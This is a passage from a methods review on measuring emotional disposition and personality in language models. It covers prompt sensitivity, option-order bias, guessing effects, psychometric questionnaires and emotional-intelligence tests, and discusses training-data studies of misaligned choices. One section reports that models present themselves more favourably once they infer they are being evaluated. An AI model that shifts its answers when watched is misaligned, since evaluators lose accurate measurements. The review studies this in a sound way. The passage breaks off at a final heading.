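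The main weakness of supplying a speaker's opening words is that they can already convey emotion. Almost any speaker will sound upset after "I can't believe this is happening", so the experiment measures how an already upset speaker continues. Researchers can make use of this effect by varying the openings from flat to desperate and finding how strong an opening must be before the speaker loses composure. They should also record the probability each model assigns to the opening. If a model would almost never produce those words, its continuation is weak evidence of how its speakers normally behave.

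### Sampling free text

The last method gives the model the start of a scene, samples many continuations, and has an emotion classifier or a judge model (a second language model that scores text) rate each one. This method can detect reactions that a list of options would leave out.

He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments do Language Models Reflect?*, used free text to study what they called affective alignment, or how closely the emotional and moral tone of a model's text matches that of a group of people. They compared responses from 36 language models with Twitter messages by two ideological groups in the United States. The models' tone differed more from that of either group than the two groups' tones differed from each other. Prompting a model to adopt one group's perspective did not eliminate the difference, and the models still had a liberal tendency.

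Comparing models with humans gives the distances a meaningful scale, which a classifier score alone lacks. But part of the gap between them may come from genre, since people tweet in reaction to something that provoked them, while models write in response to a prompt. Comparing two models trained on different data avoids this problem if they are given the same prompts, because both then produce the same genre.

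The prompt still accounts for much of the emotional tone. Qiu and colleagues compared the emotion profiles of 18 recent models' responses to 279 open-ended questions, using at least 30 responses per model to each question. The average distance between two responses to the same question was 0.062 if they came from the same model and 0.115 if from different models. For randomly paired responses, usually to different questions, it was 0.325. Researchers studying training data must detect its effect within the small gap between the first two figures, and the models they compare will be more alike than these 18.

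A base model's continuation may switch from the assistant's words to those of an angry customer. A classifier that scores the whole passage will attribute the customer's anger to the assistant, so the scored text should end where the speaker changes. Researchers also have to discard gibberish, but distressed writing can be repetitive and broken, so a strict filter may remove the passages they are looking for. They should report how much they discarded from each arm of the experiment. Common sampling settings also drop the least probable tokens at each step, which could make rare outbursts even rarer.

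Judge models have their own biases. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) found that its judge strongly favoured one position when comparing two responses, even when the responses were swapped. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and, before rescaling, gave each response the lower of its two probabilities, so a response had to do well in both positions to win.

### How much the prompt changes the result

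The results of all four methods depend on choices that should not matter, such as how the prompt is formatted. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. According to *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), the changes affected accuracy enough to alter which model scored best, and no format was always best.

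Newer models have the same problem. Parupudi put 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 instruction-tuned models in 26 ordinary set-ups. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored between 31 and 89 per cent, depending on the set-up. Results depended most on whether the researcher read the answer from generated text or from the probabilities of the options. On average, models got 31 per cent of the questions right under both scoring methods, 40 per cent under every prompt format and 60 per cent under every order of the options. Two experiments that score answers differently are therefore hard to compare, even if they use the same questions.

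In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and found that base versions were more sensitive to trivial prompt edits than instruction-tuned versions. They broke each model's score for an answer into contributions from combinations of words, then measured how much the edits changed those contributions. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a right answer into a wrong one. Adding solved examples to the prompt made models considerably less sensitive. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions had changed, so a stable answer may be partly luck.

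**Option order and labels.** Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the probability that a model chooses the letter A, averaged over all orders of the options, minus 1/k for a question with k options. An unbiased model scores zero. Every model they tested had substantial A-bias. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which is about the size that researchers can afford to train for an experiment.

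The usual remedy is to average over different orders of the answer options. Using every order of five options would take 120 prompts per item, but *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used only four orders for its four-option questions, chosen so that each option appeared once in each position. For an agreement scale, it is more natural to present the options forwards and backwards than to scramble them, although the neutral option then always stays in the middle.

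The alternative is to estimate a model's preference for each label and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova do this using about 100 questions whose correct answers are known and evenly balanced across the labels. Questions about disposition have no correct answers, so the correction would have to come from other questions, which looks unpromising. In their tests, a correction taken from a different set of questions retained at least 80 per cent of its benefit in only 22 per cent of cases, and one taken from a different prompt format or model did so in about 10 per cent.

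**Instructions and wording.** In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of prompt wording and option symbols on a model's personality-test answers with the effect of the persona it was given. They gave 13 small instruction-tuned models five personas. For each persona, they tested every combination of five versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the test item and the option symbols. Answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed by half a point to a whole point on a five-point scale. The instruction and the symbols usually affected the answers more than the item's wording did. For a substantial share of items, the changes in wording and symbols together explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did.

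Low sensitivity isn't always a good sign, though. The smallest Llama model barely reacted to some of the changes, and Schwager and colleagues attribute this to a failure to process that part of the prompt.

**The named speaker.** Changing the named speaker is meant to change a model's answers, but the size and direction of the effect vary between models. Tice and colleagues tested finished assistants with and without the sentence "You are an AI assistant". Adding it reduced the share of misaligned choices from 44 to 30 per cent in Llama 2 7B, but raised it from 35 to 41 per cent in their own model trained on unfiltered text.

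### Averaging over formats in "Alignment Pretraining"

Tice and colleagues used four prompt formats for their base models. Each began with a statement that the model was an artificial intelligence and ended with "Answer: (". The formats differed in details such as whether they included the word "Options:" and where they asked for a single letter. The published score is an average over these formats and both orders of the options.

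Some formats the researchers tried made models strongly prefer the first or second option. In most of the formats they kept, the first option drew between 40 and 60 per cent of answers across all the base models. Selecting formats for balance is reasonable because it doesn't depend on how misaligned the answers were. But a model that guesses at random also chooses the first option half the time, so balance alone does not show that a format works.

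Once the two orders are averaged, a model's preference for a position no longer favours either answer, but it still pulls every score towards 50 per cent. Suppose a model answers by position on a fifth of questions and by content on the rest, where it chooses the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time. After averaging, half of its positional answers are misaligned, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 50, or about 17 per cent. An arm that answers by position more often will therefore score closer to 50 per cent than it would on content alone.

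The researchers also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to make the models familiar with the test format. The model that became much less misaligned early in midtraining was learning to handle these questions during the same steps, so some of the change could reflect better test-taking, though Tice and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

### Separating items, prompts and models

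If every model answers every item in every prompt format, the results can be split into parts. Write the score of model m on item i with prompt p as

y(m, i, p) = μ + modelₘ + itemᵢ + promptₚ + (model × item)ₘᵢ + (model × prompt)ₘₚ + (item × prompt)ᵢₚ + error

where μ is the overall average. The item term reflects the fact that some statements attract agreement from everyone, and the prompt term does the same for formats. The model × prompt term is the extent to which a format affects one model differently from another.

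When two models have answered the same I items in the same P prompts, subtracting their average scores cancels everything they share. The variance of the difference that comes from the choice of items and prompts is then

2 × [σ²(model × item) / I + σ²(model × prompt) / P + σ²(error) / (I × P)]

The variance of the prompt term itself has disappeared, so an effect much smaller than the variation between prompts can still be detected, as in these invented composure scores.

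| Format | Original data | Added composed stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.78 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 3.24 | +0.14 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 3.58 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 4.00 | +0.15 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

The stories raised the score by nearly the same amount in every format, with a mean difference of 0.15 and a paired standard error of only about 0.01. Pairing the scores by format matters because the original model's scores range over more than a point, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If the two columns came from unrelated sets of prompts, the standard error would be about 0.37, too large to distinguish a difference of 0.15 from zero.

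That small figure reflects only the variation between formats. Training with another pair of seeds might still produce a different result, and four similar formats cover few of the possible ways to ask.

A mean of 0.15 could also come from differences of +0.90, −0.20, −0.05 and −0.05, which would suggest that the new data changed how the model handles the first format. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) draws a related distinction when it compares two prompts across nine models. It reports the size of the differences regardless of direction, which shows how much scores depend on the prompt, and separately tests whether one prompt consistently raises them. A comparison of training data needs both kinds of figure for the differences between its two arms.

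### When new data changes the reaction to the prompt

Pairing removes any effect that a prompt has equally on both models. But if the intervention changes how a model reacts to the layout or the speaker's name, that change becomes part of the measured difference.

Further training can change how a model responds to the layout of a question. In *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias that balances the position of the correct answers, one model chose the first of three options 73 per cent of the time. Its instruction-tuned version chose the first option 0.3 per cent of the time and the third 79 per cent. Changing the training data would probably have a smaller effect, but adding stories written as interviews or numbered lists could well alter how a model treats questions and options.

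Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the speaker's name can cause the same problem. Their filtered base model, which had seen very little text about AI, scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as narcissism. They suspect that it had a poor idea of how an "AI system" should behave, so its answers drifted towards chance. A model answering at random on such a test chooses the undesirable answer half the time, so a confused model can score as if it had undesirable traits.

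Their finished assistants also show the effect. Without a stated speaker, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 35 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's rate to 41 per cent and left the filtered model's at 31, which widened the gap from 4 percentage points to 10. If the aim was to change how AI characters behave, a difference that appears only under an AI label is the intended result, but it would be wrong to report it as a general change in the model's speakers.

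The probability of a whole sentence can also rise just because its wording is common in the added training data. Adding thousands of stories in which people "take a breath and start again" makes that phrase more probable everywhere, including in scenes where nobody needs calming. Candidate sentences should therefore avoid stock phrases from the added stories.

Some simple checks help to tell these explanations apart. The researcher can ask each arm questions with obvious answers in the same layout and under the same speaker label ("After the good news, Marta smiled. Was she pleased?"). If one arm now does worse on these, or has a lower valid mass or a stronger preference for the first option, its composure score is suspect. Repeating the items with a nurse, a named character and an AI system as the speaker shows how far the change extends. The researcher can also measure composure through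 both option letters and free text, since a change in how the model treats lettered options should have little effect on how it finishes a story.

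## Personality and emotion questionnaires

Questionnaires are the quickest of the four instruments to run, since a few hundred short items take minutes on a base model. The standard ones also come with scores from thousands of people. But psychologists wrote them for people who can look back on their own lives, whereas a base model's score shows how the speaker in a document would describe themselves. Researchers disagree about whether such scores predict behaviour.

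### The main questionnaires and their scoring

Personality researchers often describe people on five broad dimensions, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood, is the closest to an emotional disposition. Respondents rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, and the score for each dimension is the average of its answers. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer first subtracts those answers from 6. The IPIP-NEO-300, a free inventory of 300 statements, has 60 for neuroticism, while the Big Five Inventory has 44 statements in total for all five dimensions.

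The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) measures mood with ten pleasant and ten unpleasant words, which respondents rate from 1 to 5 for the present moment or for life in general. The ratings for each set add up to a total between 10 and 50. Most of the pleasant words describe lively states such as enthusiasm, so a serene speaker scores low on both totals. A change to the training data that made speakers calmer could therefore appear to make them less happy.

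The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has 20 statements about anxiety now and 20 about anxiety in general. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 4, so the total for each half is between 20 and 80. About half of the statements describe calm, and the scorer reverses the ratings for those.

EmotionBench applies PANAS to language models. A model completes the mood scales, and the benchmark then prompts it to imagine being in one of more than 400 situations likely to provoke a negative emotion such as anger or guilt. The model completes the scales again, and EmotionBench measures the change in its scores.

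TRAIT asks a model to choose between responses to everyday situations instead of describing itself. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, started from 71 statements in two human questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures the antisocial traits of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded the statements into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then combined each with five everyday situations drawn from a large database of common-sense knowledge. Each of the resulting 8,000 questions has four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. Two psychologists labelled the options for a sample of 200 questions and agreed with the intended labels 97.5 per cent of the time.

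These examples paraphrase or imitate the real items.

| Instrument | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five neuroticism | "Little things prey on my mind." (1 to 5) | Average after reversing some items |
| PANAS | "On edge" (1 to 5) | Separate pleasant and unpleasant totals |
| State-Trait Anxiety Inventory | "Just now I feel at peace." (1 to 4, reversed) | Total from 20 to 80 for each half |
| EmotionBench | "A colleague takes the credit for your work." | Change in the PANAS totals |
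| TRAIT | "My landlord hasn't replied for two days. What should I do?" Options include "Ring him on Monday" and "Start packing" | Share of high-trait choices |

Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with older questionnaires on eight post-trained models. When the models could answer freely, they refused 54 per cent of the Big Five Inventory's items but only 3 per cent of TRAIT's Big Five items. Reversing the order of the options still changed 34 per cent of answers to TRAIT's items, compared with 62 per cent for the Big Five Inventory.

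The models' answers also depend on the situation. For 52 per cent of the descriptions of agreeable behaviour, the models split their five answers three to two between high and low options, so a handful of scenarios would measure agreeableness poorly.

Another weakness of TRAIT for measuring emotion is that in many questions, a user describes a problem and asks for advice. The answer shows what the speaker recommends, but someone can give calm advice about a problem that would keep them awake if it were their own.

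### Results on the "Alignment Pretraining" models

Tice and colleagues gave TRAIT to their base models, using prompts that named an AI system as the speaker, and counted how often each model chose a high-trait option. In one psychopathy question, a human asks whether it would be all right to destroy someone's business in revenge. Two options recommend restraint, and the other two recommend hacking and malicious rumours.

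The Big Five scores, including neuroticism, differed very little between data mixes. On the Dark Triad, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems produced lower scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy than either the unfiltered text alone or the unfiltered text with documents about misbehaving systems. Tice and colleagues conclude that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. This seems right, since the documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, which are closely related to the traits that changed.

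The caption to the chart of Dark Triad scores attributes the lowest scores to a model trained on filtered text plus documents about misbehaving AI. None of the eleven models described in the paper fits that description, so the caption probably means the model trained on filtered text plus documents about well-behaved AI. Post-training removed most of the differences in Dark Triad scores.

This is the clearest before-and-after comparison of questionnaire scores in base models, but it provides little evidence about emotional curation. Nobody had added stories about coping with failure, so there was no particular reason to expect neuroticism to change. Tice and colleagues attribute the filtered model's higher Dark Triad scores to its poor representation of how an AI system behaves, which may also explain why its Big Five scores stayed closer to chance.

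### How guessing can look like a trait

Guessing distorts trait scores in the same way as answering by position. Half of TRAIT's options are high-trait, so if a model answers a share c of the items according to its speaker's disposition and guesses on the rest, a true high-trait rate t appears as

observed = c × t + (1 − c) × 50%

| Share answered by disposition (c) | True rate 10% appears as | True rate 90% appears as | True difference of 10 points appears as |
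|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 90% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 18% | 82% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 42% | 58% | 2 points |

If the unfiltered model had c = 0.8 and the filtered model c = 0.5, the filtered model would score 12 points higher for psychopathy even if both speakers had a true rate of 10 per cent. Guessing pulls every score towards 50 per cent, which raises scores on undesirable traits and lowers them on desirable ones. A model that had really become nastier would be unlikely to produce such a uniform pattern. The filtered model's results on both sets of traits fit guessing fairly well.

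Guessing also makes real differences look smaller, as the last column shows. The small Big Five differences may therefore understate how much the speakers differed. But if the models could otherwise do the test, no plausible amount of guessing would make a large change look like almost nothing.

We can estimate c from questions with obvious answers. If a model gets a share r of two-way questions right, and guesses whenever it does not know, then c = 2r − 1. A model that gets 75 per cent right has c = 0.5, and an observed rate of 30 per cent corrects to (30 − 25) / 0.5 = 10 per cent. In this example the correction doubles the sampling error in the observed rate. It also assumes that the model guesses equally often on obvious questions and trait questions.

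That assumption would fail if the filtered model understood the questions but had no settled idea of what an AI system is. If its scores moved well away from 50 per cent when the named speaker was a schoolteacher instead, the AI label would explain the earlier scores near 50 per cent.

The same issue affects comparisons of models before and after post-training. Lee and colleagues compared the base model Llama 2 7B with Tulu 2, an assistant made from it. Supervised fine-tuning lowered neuroticism by 16.5 points, and preference optimisation then raised it by 2.7. Fine-tuning also lowered the three Dark Triad scores by an average of 41 points. The researchers describe this as a drop of 81 per cent, so the base model must have started at about 50, the score expected from guessing. Some of the apparent improvement in character, and perhaps some of the fall in neuroticism, may reflect the model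 learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Internal consistency

Averaging items into one score makes sense only if the items rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = N × r̄ / [1 + (N − 1) × r̄]

where N is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81, and psychologists usually look for at least 0.7.

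Correlations require many respondents, and a single model counts as only one. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, solved this by combining 50 short biographies with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models. Their peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

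The base model PaLM 62B had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, depending on the trait. Its instruction-tuned versions averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Llama 2 showed the same pattern at every size, and larger base models did no better than smaller ones. A negative alpha means that scores on items meant to agree tended to move in opposite directions. This can happen when a model tends to choose high numbers regardless of the statement, because reverse scoring turns some of those high numbers into low scores.

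These results are discouraging, but the prompts may partly explain them. They began with an instruction to respond in a way that matched the biography, and base models often do not follow instructions. A questionnaire formatted as a document that the speaker had already half completed might produce more consistent answers.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, asking each question 27 times with different prompts, sampling settings and repeated runs. Tuning reduced the variability of the Big Five scores by about 40 per cent, and neuroticism was among the traits that became significantly more stable. Researchers therefore need to repeat the questions many more times with a base model than with an assistant to distinguish a difference between training mixes from noise.

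### Reverse-worded items

High internal consistency can be misleading, because a model that agrees with everything will also be consistent. Items worded in both directions expose this. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b a preference for high or low numbers, and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward-worded item ("I worry about things") and −1 for a reverse-worded one ("I keep my cool"). If F and R are the average raw answers to the two kinds of item, then

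trait estimate = m + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − m

Here are invented neuroticism scores for two training mixes on a five-point scale.

| Training mix | Forward items (F) | Reverse items (R) | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| Added composed stories | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

Neuroticism is the same in both models, but the second tends to answer with lower numbers. A researcher using only forward-worded items would therefore report that the stories had lowered neuroticism by 0.3, while one using only reverse-worded items would report that they had raised it by the same amount.

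Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with 20,993 people. People who agreed more with forward-worded neuroticism items agreed less with reverse-worded ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Across the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. The share of systematic variation due to bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is this correlation. That share is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Five of the models gave the same number to every item in the inventory.

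A study of 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk found that the average correlation between items was 0.61 in tests with few or no reverse-worded items, which is normally a sign of an excellent scale. In tests with a balance of normal and reverse-worded items, it fell to nearly zero. The bias was somewhat weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

The 84 per cent figure describes differences among 56 models, not the share of any one model's score that is due to bias. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes any bias they share. But text added to the training data could change the bias, as in the invented example, so researchers should calculate it for every training mix. Meyer and colleagues did not test base models. They doubt that post-training explains the bias, because the bias ran in different directions in different models, which suggests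 that base models may have it too.

Neither of the two PANAS scales has reverse-worded items, so a preference for high numbers raises both totals. Subtracting one total from the other cancels this bias but also removes information about arousal. EmotionBench's before-and-after difference also cancels a constant bias, as long as the distressing situation does not change how the model uses the scale.

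### The expected structure of traits

People's answers to questions about worry, anger and low mood, which measure neuroticism, tend to correlate more with each other than with their answers about sociability. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups of items. If a model's answers to the neuroticism items split into unrelated groups, or group with its answers about tidiness, its neuroticism score has no clear meaning.

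*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Big Five tests for models, and one of its three questions is whether the factors found in models match those found in humans. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which they did not match. Serapio-García and colleagues ran a related test that included base models. They correlated scores on the 300-item inventory with scores on the 44-item one, averaging over the five traits, because two questionnaires that measure the same trait should give similar results.

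| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

For the base models, scores on one questionnaire barely predicted scores on the other. More neurotic people report more negative and less positive mood on PANAS. The instruction-tuned models reproduced this pattern well, but the base models did not. Han and colleagues similarly found that higher neuroticism went with lower scores on a self-regulation questionnaire in the tuned models, as it does in people, but they found no reliable link in the base models.

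Even the successful results should be interpreted narrowly. Serapio-García and colleagues produced variation by giving one model different biographies, so the correlations they found describe how a model portrays different people. That is relevant to a base model, which has no single speaker. But a change to the training data could make every speaker a little calmer without altering those correlations, and a model could also portray people consistently without becoming calmer.

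### Equivalence between two models

Comparing two scores also requires that the items mean the same thing to both models. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In a simple version, the expected answer to item j is

expected answer = τⱼ + λⱼ × θ

where τⱼ is how readily respondents agree with the item whatever their trait and λⱼ is how strongly the item reflects the trait. Both numbers must be the same in the two models if a difference in average scores is to reflect a difference in θ.

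If the added stories often contain the phrase "kept her cool", the new model might endorse "I keep my cool" much more strongly without any change on the other neuroticism items. A one-point change in one of ten items shifts the average by 0.1, which is about the size of effect an experiment might be designed to detect. Checking the difference for each item separately would show that the shift came from a single item.

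Direct tests of whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in base models trained on different data seem to be lacking. The best related evidence comes from comparisons between languages. According to *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, deployed assistants had recognisable questionnaire profiles, but identifying a model from its profile worked less well across languages than within one. If translating an item can change what it measures, training on different text might do so too. The filtered model's trouble with the words "AI system" is a likely example.

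### Socially desirable answers

Assistants, like people, tend to present themselves favourably on questionnaires. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that recent models are consistently high in openness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. Early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on the Dark Triad, which the review links to their uncurated training text. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes experiments in which models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each Big Five scale once the models could infer that someone was evaluating them.

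Reverse-worded items do not solve this problem. A speaker who wants to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm speaker would. In the equation used by Meyer and colleagues, desirability therefore counts as part of the trait.

One remedy is to make the respondent choose between statements that sound equally good. A suitable pair might be "I recover quickly from setbacks" and "I keep my promises", with the respondent rating how strongly it prefers one to the other. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tested such a format on nine instruction-following models. Ordinary agreement scales showed large desirability effects. The matched pairs reduced these effects substantially and still largely recovered the personality profiles the researchers had specified.

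All of this evidence comes from post-trained models, but base models may have the same problem for a different reason. Training on stories about composure could teach a model that admirable characters describe themselves as composed. The characters it writes would then score lower on neuroticism whether or not they handled setbacks any better. Han and colleagues found neuroticism about one standard deviation lower in tuned models than in base ones, and a questionnaire alone cannot show how much of that difference comes from a change in self-presentation.

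### Memorised items

The standard questionnaires are widely available online, often with scoring keys and discussions of what a healthy answer looks like, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that exposure to the items would not by itself make a model's answers consistent with its behaviour. That is a fair defence of their study, which found that the two were inconsistent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to interpret a questionnaire score on its own.

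There is little direct evidence. Meyer and colleagues found that scores from forward- and reverse-worded items differed less on personality tests than on tests of attitudes to risk. Their combined measure of bias averaged 0.30 for the personality tests and 0.51 for the risk tests. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests. However, all their models were post-trained, and the two kinds of test differ in many other ways.

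Researchers who train their own base models can search the corpus for the questionnaire items, and should do so separately for each data mix. A filter aimed at distressed writing could also remove forum posts in which people share their anxiety scores. The resulting change in the model's scores would then reflect the loss of questionnaire text as well as the loss of distressed writing. Rewording the items without changing their meaning also helps, provided that nobody publishes the new wordings before the models are trained.

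### Whether scores predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who prompted models with up to nine levels of each trait, using 104 adjectives such as "anxious" and "easygoing" with qualifiers such as "extremely". In 11 of 12 models, questionnaire scores followed the requested levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. They then gave the most capable models the same sorts of description and had them write text such as social media posts, collecting 56,250 responses from each model. The requested personality also appeared in this text. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news item from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real behaviour.

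Han and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. For each trait-task pair, they checked whether the relationship ran in the direction expected from research on people. Only about 24 per cent of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Neuroticism had the lowest share of the Big Five, at 45 per cent across all its relationships. The largest Qwen model, at 82 per cent, was the only model clearly above chance.

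The researchers also gave the models an agreeable persona and tested whether each measure could detect it. Self-reported agreeableness detected it easily, with logistic regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, where zero means the measure gives no information about the persona. The models' tendency to give in to the user's opinion barely detected it, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. A self-regulation persona likewise changed the models' self-descriptions but did not reliably change their risk-taking.

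The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When a prompt asks for an extremely anxious speaker, the questionnaire answers and the posts can both sound anxious because the same adjective influences both. This shows that a questionnaire can detect a change of speaker that also appears in text, but not that a score obtained without such a prompt predicts anything. Comparisons of training data involve no such adjective. Han and colleagues' test is harder and more useful because the behaviour they chose is much further from the questionnaire's wording.

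Their test may be too hard in some respects. A model's self-reported agreeableness could predict how often it gives in to users, but in the opposite direction from people, and the main measure would count that as a failure. The tasks may also be unreliable. Random variation in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of task)

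If the true correlation were 0.6 and the reliabilities were 0.9 for the questionnaire and 0.2 for the task, the observed correlation would be only 0.25. Such a low reliability for the task is plausible, since Meyer and colleagues found that consistency collapsed in balanced behavioural tasks as it did in questionnaires. Their results suggest that some failures to predict behaviour come from poor measures of behaviour, though they do not support the use of questionnaires.

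Later work has not settled the matter. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent profiles, with personality traits more stable than symptom scales, but does not check them against outside behaviour. Neither of the two main studies tested the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour in base models. Han and colleagues gave base models the questionnaires but not the behavioural tasks, because the tuned models had more stable profiles. Serapio-García and colleagues ran the text-writing test only on instruction-tuned models.

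An experiment on training data could test whether questionnaires measure more than how a model describes itself. One group of models would train on stories in which people call themselves calm but face no difficulties. Another would train on stories in which people handle difficulties calmly but never describe their own temperament. If only the self-descriptions lowered neuroticism scores, the questionnaire would mostly be measuring self-description. If the calm actions also lowered scores, and the models trained on them wrote steadier responses to new setbacks, the case for using questionnaires as a quick early test would be much stronger.

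## Tests of emotional intelligence

A test of emotional intelligence describes a situation and scores the answer against a key. The test-taker might have to name what someone feels, work out what caused the feeling, or choose the response most likely to help. Most questions are about other people. These tests measure skill, so a high score does not show that the speakers in a model's text stay calm. After a change to the training data, they are mainly useful for checking that the model still understands distress.

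### Human tests given to assistants

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six assistants, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, on five tests that psychologists had written for people. Each assistant took each test ten times. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker chooses which emotion, such as relief, an employee is most likely to feel. The chance column below shows the average score for random answers.

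| Test | Items | Task | Chance | People | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | 44 | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | 42 | Choose the likely emotion, or its likely cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends | 20 | Choose the pair of emotions that fits a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
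| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | 28 | Choose two of four thoughts about one's own setback at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | 20 | Choose how to deal with another person's emotion at work | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The assistants averaged 81 per cent on the tests and the people 56 per cent. The human scores come from the tests' original validation studies, mostly of students, so they are only a rough benchmark.

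People score close to chance on the Regulation test. Two of the four thoughts in each question are helpful and earn half a point each, so random choices would score 50 per cent. The questions ask what the test-taker would think, so many people presumably reported their habits instead of looking for the best answer. If so, their score partly reflects disposition, while the assistants' score reflects knowledge of the right answer.

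The tests look close to saturated for finished assistants. The six averages ranged only from 76 to 84 per cent, and the models are now old. The assistants also agreed closely on the items, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from debatable answer keys, which rest on expert opinion or psychological theory. In one question, a new employee finds his colleagues unfriendly, and a sensible person might advise him either to make an effort to talk to them or to concentrate on doing his job well.

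### EmoBench and EQ-Bench

*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, created by hand specifically for language models. They cover two skills: understanding emotions and applying that understanding to a problem.

EQ-Bench's task has changed considerably over time. In the original version, the model reads a tense dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. The score depends on how close the ratings are to a reference answer. Models that do well also tend to do well on tests of general ability, so a lower score after a data intervention could simply mean the model has become weaker overall.

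*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes the current version, EQ-Bench 3, as a move from passive understanding to active emotional intelligence. The model role-plays situations involving subjects such as parenting, relationship conflict and tension at work, and must explain what the people involved think and feel before it replies. In other tasks, it analyzes a transcript. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scores the answers against a list of criteria and compares pairs of models on the same scenario. These comparisons produce an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players.

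LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page lists 45 scenarios and scores for only two models, Grok-4.1 Thinking at 1586 and Grok-4.1 at 1585. On the usual Elo scale, a one-point lead means winning 50.1 per cent of comparisons, so the two are effectively tied. Two models are too few to show much about the current state of the field. Elo ratings have no maximum, so the sign of saturation would be a judge that could no longer tell strong models apart.

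### Which tests work on a base model

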